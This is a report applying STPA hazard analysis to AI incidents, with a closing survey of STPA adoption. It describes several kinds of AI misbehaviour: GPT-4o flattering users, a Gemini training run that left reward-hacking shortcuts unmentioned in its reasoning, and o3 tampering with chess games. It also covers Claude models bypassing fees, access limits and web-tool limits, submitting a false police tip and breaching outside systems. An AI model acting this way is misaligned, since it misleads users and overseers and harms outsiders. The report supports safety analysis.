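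Some invented numbers show how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose a user asks about the cereal café, and the model can write an honest answer or a flattering one. The primary signal gives them 0.8 and 0.5. A signal that follows users' approval gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If *w* is the share of the reward that depends on approval, the total is:

reward = (1 − *w*) × primary signal + *w* × approval

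Two teams each propose a change that raises *w* by 0.3.

| | *w* | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Either change alone | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Both changes | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Each team tests its own change and finds that honesty is still rewarded more than flattery, but the combined changes reward flattery more. Only a test of the combined model can show this, and OpenAI's tests of that model did not measure flattery.

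The A/B test examined the combined model, but it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used to train it. Before the update, a thumbs-up was some evidence that an answer had helped. Once training rewarded thumbs-up ratings, a high rating could also mean that the model had learned what makes people press the button. The decision-makers treated the ratings as independent confirmation, although they partly repeated the training signal. The railway's test had a similar problem, because its contractors labelled both the training and test photographs.

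The other metric, daily visits, had a similar weakness. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use a chatbot more, so this does not prove that heavy use harms anyone, but it does mean that more daily visits are not clearly a good sign. A rating given seconds after an answer cannot reflect what the user does the following month. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, dated 29 April, OpenAI also admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

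An average also conceals what happens to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an A/B test had 100,000 participants, about 70 would be in that group:

100,000 × 0.0007 = 70

Even if all 70 switched from approval to disapproval, the overall rating would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. Some of them might well prefer the version that agreed with their delusions, which would raise the rating. So the average user may well have liked HH, and the loudest critics were not a representative sample either. The decision-makers' mistake was to treat the average preference as a measure of safety.

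How much the thumbs signal contributed remains uncertain. OpenAI called its findings an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models there, blamed some of the behaviour on a system message that accompanied the launch. OpenAI could have trained a second model without the thumbs signal and compared the two, as it once did to study the filters for DALL·E 2, but it reported no such comparison in either of its posts.

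### A rollback to another sycophantic version

OpenAI reverted to a model from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. This is further evidence about the cause of the sycophancy, and it makes it unclear whether reverting to GG was enough to fix it. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding over earlier models.

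If GG already flattered people, the reward signal added in April cannot be the whole cause. The rollback was also less safe than it looked:

*OpenAI provides a rollback to the March version while that version is also sycophantic [hazard: ChatGPT reinforces a vulnerable user's delusions or plans].*

Mass complaints led OpenAI to roll back the update, but complaints are unlikely to reveal a milder form of the same fault. Few users would post a screenshot of an answer that is only slightly too agreeable. OpenAI's other source of information at the time was an investigations team that looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

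The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, and at least one of the deaths followed conversations that had begun before its release, so these cases cannot be used to measure the harm HH did. They are a reason for an investigation to cover the months before and after HH as well.

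### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial, and describe the known limitations of even small updates. In July, Georgetown Law observed that nobody outside the company could check whether it had kept these promises.

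On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes the report. The model was less lazy than its predecessor but worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In April 2025 a poor result for deception would not normally have stopped a launch, so the cancellation is some public evidence that the process has changed in practice on this point.

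The cancellation does not settle whether a tester's unease can now stop a release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, so the decision-makers had numbers to support cancelling it. In the GPT-4o case, all the numbers favored release. OpenAI has promised to block a launch even when testers' concerns conflict with the numbers, but there is no public example of it doing so.

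Smaller updates now receive more scrutiny. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update to two existing models, has sections on mental health, deceiving users, and performance in cases that users had flagged. The GPT-4o update had no comparable report. Some checks also come earlier. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before OpenAI's staff use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release in turn. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release that August and paused some internal work because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities.

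The release process remained under pressure from above. In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set the goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. That goal is also a control action, and it reaches the same people who decide whether a model is too agreeable. An analyst would ask what they do when the goal conflicts with their judgement of the model.

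### Auditors and regulators as higher controllers

In April 2025 the highest controller in this structure was inside OpenAI. Jackson argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public, even when it decides well. Governments have since added controllers above the companies, but these controllers have limited powers over releases.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published in July 2025, too late to apply to the April update. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories assess severe risks before release and send a report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. They also report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's mental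 health. The Act allows the Commission to demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Sycophancy comes closest to manipulation, but manipulation in the Code means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, whereas GPT-4o flattered people because its training rewarded approval. A company could therefore follow the Code carefully and still not test for sycophancy. Georgetown Law reports that, ten days before the update, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the pre-release risk assessment in its own framework.

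In the United States, six companies agreed on further controls with the Trump administration in December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give these dates:

| Deadline | Commitment |
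|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

The commitments are voluntary, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which would not cover a chatbot praising someone for giving up medication. None of the listed commitments allows an auditor to stop a release. In STPA's terms, the auditor provides feedback, but is part of a control loop only if a board or a regulator reads the findings and can act on them.

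According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), existing incident reports rely largely on public data and so leave out sensitive records that would help explain the cause. In the GPT-4o case, those records would include the Slack channel, the A/B results and the name of whoever approved the launch, which an auditor could still see but outsiders cannot. Government guidance on such cases is only beginning. NIST, the US standards agency, lists sycophancy as a malfunction in its workshop slides on AI incidents and plans recommendations for responding to such incidents.

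Moving the decision upwards would not by itself have prevented this release. A regulator who received the formal results in April 2025 would have seen good evaluations and satisfied users, and would probably have approved the update as well. A higher controller needs the information that the lower one set aside:

*The auditor must receive a record of every objection that the decision-makers overruled, with their reasons, before the release reaches all users.*

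This would also produce the record missing from OpenAI's account. After a year or two, the auditor could compare the objections with what happened after each release and learn how seriously to take a tester who says a model feels off.

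## When training and testing create the hazard: two disclosures of October 2026

OpenAI's mistake with the GPT-4o update came at release. Developers can also create a hazard earlier, through how they train or test a model. Google and Anthropic each published an account of such a hazard in October 2026, four days apart. At Google, a training penalty weakened the evidence that developers use to detect misbehaviour. At Anthropic, models that staff were testing or using at work acted on outsiders' websites. The control structures described here are an interpretation of the companies' accounts and press reports, not either company's own analysis.

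### A penalty on the model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or use another program to monitor it, to see how the model reached its answer. The text is especially useful for catching reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut its developers did not intend. For example, a model asked to repair a program may instead alter the program's tests so that they pass. A monitor can easily catch this if the model has written that it will change the tests.

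Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in the LessWrong thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

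If the 26 per cent is a fair measure of how many more shortcuts the model took, the figures combine as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |

Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

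In STPA's terms, the training team is the controller, the model in training is the controlled process, the penalty is a control action and the written reasoning is feedback. A penalty for shortcuts should change what the model does. This one also changed the text that the team would read to find out whether the penalty had worked. A manager who fines staff for every mistake they report has the same problem, because fewer reports could mean fewer mistakes or more silence. The unsafe control action is:

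*The training team provides a penalty on written reasoning while it relies on that reasoning to find shortcuts [hazard: the developers cannot detect the shortcuts that their model takes].*

Invented scores show why training would produce this result. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.6 points on average, and a shortcut earns 1. The grader subtracts 0.8 when it recognizes a shortcut, which it does only if the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

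| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model drifts towards unmentioned shortcuts even without a plan to deceive anyone. If the grader could recognize every shortcut from the solution alone, mentioned and unmentioned shortcuts would both score 0.2, and honest attempts would score higher.

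### How Google measured the damage

The training run was small and not part of any production model, so the error did not reach users. Google analysed the run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on written reasoning. In the passage Cheng quotes, Google explains how it measured the effect, but not who noticed the error or how long it lasted.

Google also examined a comparable run with "thought visibility" removed, presumably meaning that the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made the model take more shortcuts, because models may discover more of them as training continues, and the quoted result for the comparison run covers only mentions.

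The measurement was possible because Google could recognize signs of hacking in the solutions themselves. Without that source of information, the fall in hacking vocabulary would have looked like success. Hence a requirement:

*While a penalty for shortcuts is in use, the training team must receive a count of shortcuts that does not depend on the model's written reasoning.*

A team can reliably follow a rule against such penalties only if it knows before each run which text every grader will receive. Dragan and Popa present the affected run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, so the accident went against the company's own practice.

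Testers could have found the shortcuts in the finished model if they had examined its solutions. Relying on its reasoning would have made the model look better than it was. Even a careful test would probably have missed the cause. A model that leaves 36.4 per cent of its shortcuts unmentioned may always have done so, and only an earlier version or a comparison run can show that it changed. OpenAI needed the same kind of comparison to trace the excess of men in its images to a data filter.

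The model's behaviour was part of the cause, since it was already taking shortcuts at the start of the run, when it mentioned almost nine in ten of them. The penalty explains much of its later silence about the shortcuts, but not its original tendency to take them.

Cheng also points out that this kind of feedback has a weakness even without any training error, because developers may not know how far a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at this, but nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist yet.

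### Tests on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions of its Claude models into four categories. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

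The best-known case involves the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

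According to Park Jeong-hwan's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), most of the cases in the report came from evaluations that Anthropic deliberately ran on the live internet. Some benchmarks ask a model to find obscure information on the web, which is hard to imitate offline. AI companies normally run these benchmarks on the real web, and a company has to do the same to compare its scores with those of other models.

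Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, both to measure average performance and to catch rare behaviour. On the live internet, this repetition makes evaluation itself a hazardous process. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, the company runs each of them 1,000 times, and the model does something harmful to an outsider in one run out of 50,000. The expected number of harmful acts is:

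200 × 1,000 / 50,000 = 4

The attempt to measure the failure rate caused four incidents involving real people or organizations, even though the rate itself, 0.002 per cent, would look excellent in a table of results.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published a month later, describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A hazard analysis would also cover the test's own effects on people outside it, who have not agreed to take part.

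Two months before the October disclosures, Ward (2026) objected in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* to tests that put outsiders at risk. He cites a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model had to beat a chess program that it could not defeat fairly. The model tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its runs. The experiment put no outsiders at risk, so it supports his objection by showing that researchers can detect a tendency to work around obstacles without using anyone else's website. But a chess game cannot show what a model will do when it encounters a police form, and most evaluators would not think to build a copy of one.

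### What the evaluators believed

Anthropic found the October cases while following up more serious incidents from cybersecurity tests. The two sets of cases involve different mistaken beliefs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during evaluations that an outside partner had built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, so the evaluators' process model of the environment was wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner.

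In the web-search evaluations, the evaluators knew about the connection because they had chosen it. Judging by how they set up the tests, they wrongly expected the model to stay within limits that the tasks did not always state. According to Park, Anthropic acknowledges that it might have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had clearly specified the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries.

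| | Cybersecurity tests | Web evaluations and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the internet | On by mistake | Mostly on by design |
| Likely mistaken belief | The test cannot reach outsiders | The model will not do anything to outsiders |
| Instructions to the model | You are in a simulation without internet access | Sometimes unclear about what was allowed |
| Main source of discovery | Later review of transcripts | Later review of transcripts |

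The middle column calls for a check on the connection. For the cases in the right-hand column, such a check would have shown only what the evaluators already knew. The Philadelphia case needs a different statement:

*The staff provide a task on randomly selected live web pages while the model can submit forms without anyone's approval [hazard: a public authority receives false information].*

The word "randomly" matters. The person who wrote the task could not have known that it would lead to a site about murders, but could have known that some web pages have forms that send messages to real people.

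### Eighty-one days

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it. The police had not known about it until then. They found it marked as spam in the website's records, and it had never gone to investigators.

Most of the delay in warning the police came before Anthropic knew about the incident. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the incident more than two months after it happened. The incident was on 18 July, so the company took at least 62 days to discover it, until 18 September or later, and then at most 19 days to warn the police. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus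 Tip*, emphasizes that the company did not inform the police for months. For much of that time, nobody had found the relevant transcript, so the company had nothing to tell them.

Anthropic had the necessary information from the start in its transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did, but the information did not reach anyone who could act on it. In July the company began to review the transcripts of its evaluations. Its account of that review shows how a mistaken belief can also limit the search for its consequences. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the four cybersecurity incidents. The AI agent doing the search missed some other transcripts in which Claude had access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident,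 which dated from January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, about 2 per cent. This scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It was much broader than the earlier scan that had missed a case, but it still relied on a Claude model to review other Claude models. If the reviewer shares their mistaken views about which actions are acceptable, it could fail to report those actions.

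A few reports came from outside the transcripts. Staff first noticed the use of link-shortening services in the company's own work, and Park writes that the operator of one service also reported it. The police could not have reported the tip, because the website never forwarded it to them.

The minimal impact in Philadelphia is also weak evidence that the process was safe. The tip did not divert investigators because the police website treated it as spam, a safeguard that Anthropic neither designed nor controlled. A more convincing tip about a named person could have had worse consequences. The police said technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement, which makes the company responsible for stopping a false tip before it is submitted, rather than the website for filtering it out afterwards.

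### How far the models were to blame

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. This explains some cases better than others. In the Philadelphia case, as Fortune describes it, the model was instructed to carry out tasks on whatever pages it received, and a form is an obvious thing to fill in. The task's author therefore bears much of the responsibility, though a sensible person with the same instructions would not have sent the police an invented lead. In another case, the model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission. The model bears more responsibility there, and more still where it went around a fee or an access restriction.

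Commentators put less emphasis on the model than Anthropic did in explaining the cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* (2026) attributes them to an environment that misinformed the model by accident. Anthropic's experiment shows that this is only part of the explanation. Anthropic reports that when researchers edited one transcript to include stronger signs of a real environment, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned, but adds that the models stayed within the exercise, did not try to hide evidence and sometimes tried to stop the task.

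Training also contributes to the tendency. Anthropic explains that its models learn many skills by reinforcement learning in imperfect environments. If a model is rewarded for exploiting a loophole or getting around a restriction, it may do the same elsewhere. So part of what looks like the model's own contribution comes from an earlier control loop, in which a training team chose the rewards. Google's training run began with the same kind of shortcut.

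Tests of the finished model did in a sense reveal these problems, since many of the incidents occurred during tests. But web-search benchmarks usually score the final answer, so a model that gets the right answer by going around a restriction can score as well as one that follows the rules. Evaluators had to read the transcripts to see the difference. They could also have used a harmless copy of a website to find the model's tendency to submit forms. No test of Claude could have shown that a company would take more than two months to notice what its model had done in July.

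### What disconnecting the tests changes

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports this step. If the connection really is off, a model under evaluation cannot submit a form to the police or run commands on a university's server, however many times it tries, so the measure works without anyone having to predict which websites are sensitive.

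Ending online evaluations does not address everything in the report, because some of the actions occurred while staff were using Claude for their own work. Anthropic has also extended its review to training environments with internet access. Outside organizations run tests too, and the UK's AI Security Institute has reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

The order to disconnect is itself a control action, and somebody has to check that it worked. In the cybersecurity tests, everyone involved could have believed that the connection was already off. A written policy would not have corrected that belief, but this requirement might have:

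*Before each evaluation begins, the evaluators must receive the result of a test showing whether the model can reach the internet.*

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a partial solution. A classifier monitors in real time for models that probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This shortens the delay from months to moments for the cases it recognizes. It would probably not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because access to live pages was part of the task. For tests that stay online, Anthropic needs a similar check on the action itself, such as holding every form submission until a person or program confirms where it would go.

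Disconnecting a test from the internet also makes it less informative about behaviour on the real web. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the behaviour of six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially. Stating the correct purpose and stating a false one shifted the results in opposite directions.

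This matters for Anthropic's choice, though the study did not compare online tests with offline ones. A copy of a website may give a model clues about what the evaluators want to learn, and the model may then behave differently than it would on the original. In the study, models behaved worse when they recognized a test, whereas evaluators often worry that they will behave better. A company therefore cannot just assume that real use will be more dangerous than its offline results and add a safety margin.

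Anthropic will also find it harder to compare its models with competitors' on web-search benchmarks while its own tests are offline. That gives staff a reason to restore access quickly. People who don't need the scores should therefore decide when to reconnect, and they should know how long the company currently takes to discover a harmful action.

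## What happens when organizations try the method

Outside researchers carried out most of the hazard analyses described so far, using published documents and a few interviews. A company that applied STPA to its own machine learning teams would have better information. It would also need people with the time to do the work and permission to write down what they found.

### Thirty practitioners hear about STPA

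*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies, conducted between June and August 2022. They worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning and would probably be the people who had to use the method. Eleven were researchers, nine reviewers or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

Four of the six companies had a formal ethics review, but the interviewees defined risk differently. Some meant harm to users or marginalized groups, and others meant a breach of human rights or of the company's own AI principles. They usually began by listing possible harms from the literature and brainstorming. Engineers then ran tests, and some managers also examined how the product teams worked. After a launch, the interviewees had no rigorous way to find harms and relied on users, journalists or outside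 auditors to report them.

Most of the obstacles they described concerned rewards and authority. Product teams get credit for launching and researchers for publishing, and a risk review can delay both. One product manager could not tell whether researchers or product managers were responsible for checking that a test dataset was representative. An ethics analyst noted that the team that assesses a component may have no power to act on the result, which in STPA's terms means that feedback reaches someone who has no control action to take.

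The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it for another ten. The interviewees thought both methods would give their work a structure it lacked. They liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose, whereas FMEA seemed to ignore the setting in which a product is used. They doubted that either method would work for a model without a defined use, and some thought control loops would oversimplify social relations.

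They also expected resistance. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would have to hire a new type of person. Several wanted evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it. A research scientist mentioned the more basic difficulty of getting anyone to "write down a model of the entire system", which STPA's second step requires.

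These are first impressions from people without safety training, and the discussions ran out of time before covering loss scenarios properly. The sample probably also leans towards enthusiasm, since people who already work on ethical risk have more reason than product engineers to welcome a method for it. Martelaro and others, in an earlier interview study that Rismani and colleagues cite, had only eight participants but were more pessimistic. They concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

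Two Dutch studies, both involving Dobbe, extend the question to other sectors. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, examine how lessons from system safety could help governments. The work was motivated by concern about systems that discriminate against citizens or make mistakes on a large scale, according to TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* (2024). Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, studied the financial industry. They collected vulnerabilities from the literature, sorted them into eight dimensions and checked these in interviews about two real uses of machine learning. The financial study tested whether practitioners recognized the problems, not whether they could carry out an STPA.

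### Google's pilot

Google has gone much further than interviews, though in a different field. According to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), it first used STPA in 2020, to keep services such as Maps running reliably. Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, described a pilot in 2021. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose repair "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had been done earlier. If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took five months of one engineer's work, which is little work for preventing four major incidents.

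The estimate is a judgement made after the incidents had happened, and it is easier to recognize a defect as important when one knows what it caused. To judge the method, one would also want to know how many incidents from the same period the analysis would have missed, and how many of the defects would never have mattered.

The company then expanded the work. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a December 2024 USENIX article by Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, reports that engineers have analysed some of Google's most complex systems. Each analysis took weeks of engineers' time, and together the analyses produced hundreds of scenarios.

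The main example is an outage in 2021. A Google program tracks how much computing capacity each internal service uses and lowers the quotas of services that use less than they have. The usage figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it calculated a smaller quota, as its designers intended. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody received notice of it, and the service failed when the reduction took effect.

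This illustrates STPA's reasoning well, because the engineers had worked hard on calculating quotas but much less on the information used in the calculation. It is weaker evidence that STPA can identify a problem before it causes an outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe the analysis before they describe the outage, but do not date the analysis. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes what seems to be the same outage and appears to count it among those that Google analysed afterwards.

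### A road closure that never reached the map

A better test of foresight comes from Google Maps, where engineers used STPA on a program that did not exist yet. Theo Klein, who led the analysis, describes it in the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Under the design, which reviewers had approved, the program would regularly receive a file of closed roads from an outside supplier, compare it with the previous file, and add or remove closures on the map accordingly.

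The flaw appears over three files:

1. The first file does not list 25th Street as closed.
2. The second file does. The program finds the difference and tries to add the closure, but the attempt fails.
3. The third file also lists the closure. It matches the second file, so the program finds no difference and does nothing.

The street stays open on the map, and Google may direct drivers into a parade. The program's process model was wrong because it treated the previous file as a record of what was on the map. The engineers corrected the design by giving the program feedback from the map.

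They found about three such gaps in the first hour and a half. Five engineers spent a total of about 27 hours, including the time to rewrite the design, and found seven flaws, or about one every four hours. Klein and colleagues compare a similar figure, 26 hours, with the months of repair work needed if the flaws had been found later.

The saving is less certain than the cost, since nobody knows what testers would have caught before the launch. An ordinary test could have revealed the 25th Street flaw if it had made one update fail and then supplied another file. STPA led the engineers to ask what the program would assume before there was a program to test. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, makes a stronger claim for the method, telling engineers that it can help them become "a 1000x engineer".

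The team had analysed only about a fifth of the control structure. Klein says Google's engineers rarely finish an STPA, usually because they find so much in the first part. The engineers also rank scenarios by how many ways each could happen and how much it would cost to prevent. Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer at Google, contrasts this approach with that of the "absolutists" at MIT, whose method has to suit nuclear plants and aircraft carriers.

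Stopping early is reasonable if the goal is a map. But if the other four-fifths of the structure contained flaws at the same rate, the team would have missed 28 of 35. The real number may be lower, since engineers tend to begin where they expect trouble. Either way, a company that stops early cannot claim to have covered every control action, and that coverage is the main reason safety engineers accept STPA's long lists.

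### Why trained engineers did not continue

Google has had more trouble spreading the method than using it to find flaws. Holthaus, who teaches STPA there, reports that training began in 2021 with a class of 40. The engineers were interested in stories such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander but did not see how they applied to software, so the teachers replaced many of the stories with cases from Google.

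A two-day workshop taught only how to draw control structures. Its seven participants brought seven unrelated systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful advice. Participants found it hardest to decide how much detail to include. A typical diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, although one with only four revealed a controller that lacked the information it needed.

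A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems. Google has since made short tutorials and begun work on a self-paced course in which engineers analyse their own system as they learn. Holthaus still expects an STPA expert to join them to complete the analysis.

This is the most informative evidence about adoption, because it comes from an advocate describing what did not work. The software engineers worked at a company that supported the method and had its own examples, while the practitioners in the 2022 interviews had neither. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough STPA for a pilot within a few weeks, but few machine learning teams include such a person.

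### A team and its leaders as the system

Google has also applied STPA to a team. In *STPA for program management*, Ram and Holthaus (2025) analysed a group that selects and adapts training material on generative AI for Google's employees. Their control structure runs from the company's leaders through this group to learning representatives in each division. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or about 50 hours of work between them.

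The divisions took part unevenly, and nobody knew what effect the training had. Ram and Holthaus traced part of the problem to the link with the leaders, who provide staff and support and receive reports on the programme's status. They recommended better reports to give the leaders a reason to provide more support. They also recommended more feedback from the representatives on the material and a better assessment of its effect.

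This case resembles the company that Leveson and Thomas analysed in their handbook, and it shows that a small team can draw its own managers as controllers. But the stakes were low, because the group taught employees about AI and did not train or release a model, and asking leaders for more support is unlikely to offend them. Ram and Holthaus call the analysis "not exhaustive", and the improvements they list are their own assessment.

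### The chief engineer's office in the diagram

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, analysed one of its own machine learning tools. The tool, described in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023), reads the weekly reports of managers who deal with customers. One language model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone, and another compares them across customers. If two customers' problems are at least 65 per cent similar, the tool passes them to a person as a possible "enterprise risk", such as a supply shortage at a launch site that affects several missions.

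The Corporate Chief Engineer's Office sponsored the tool and appears in the diagram as a controller. One hazard is that managers leave bad news out of their reports. No test of the two models could detect this, because the omitted problems are not in the reports. The office's control action is to train managers to report problems, and its feedback is the number and source of negative items.

If a manager's feedback includes nothing negative, the office cannot tell whether the week went well or the manager hid a problem. If the office judges managers by how many problems they report, they may fill their reports with trivial complaints. The office would learn more by comparing the reports with problems that customers raised directly.

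Crombie and Byrne identified 13 control structures, most of which seem to be single loops like this one, and derived 69 loss scenarios from unsafe control actions. They list another 86 in which a correct action is not carried out or the controlled process goes wrong. The total of 155 is a poor measure of how dangerous the tool is. They wrote 39 of the scenarios by giving each control structure three, so twice as many structures would have produced twice as many of these scenarios. The three parts of the first group also add up to 83 (39 + 19 + 25) rather than 69, which is inconsistent unless some scenarios belong to more than one part.

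The more than 100 mitigations are more useful. Some concern the models, such as the choice of training data. Others say that the office that sponsored the tool should appoint independent reviewers, respond to security tests and justify the hours spent. So analysts inside a company can direct requirements at a more senior office, at least when the requirements are mild. When the same two analysts examined a second system, which finds faint objects in infrared images, they focused more on technical faults than on how people would develop it.

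### Language models as assistants

If the shortage of experts limits the use of STPA, a language model could do some of their work, as Hong, Timperley and Kästner propose in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). They describe STPA as labour-intensive and mainly used in fields such as aviation, and they want to bring it to software with machine learning components. In one of their examples, a check on a model's output becomes unsafe when it suppresses correct answers. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) also combines the method with language models.

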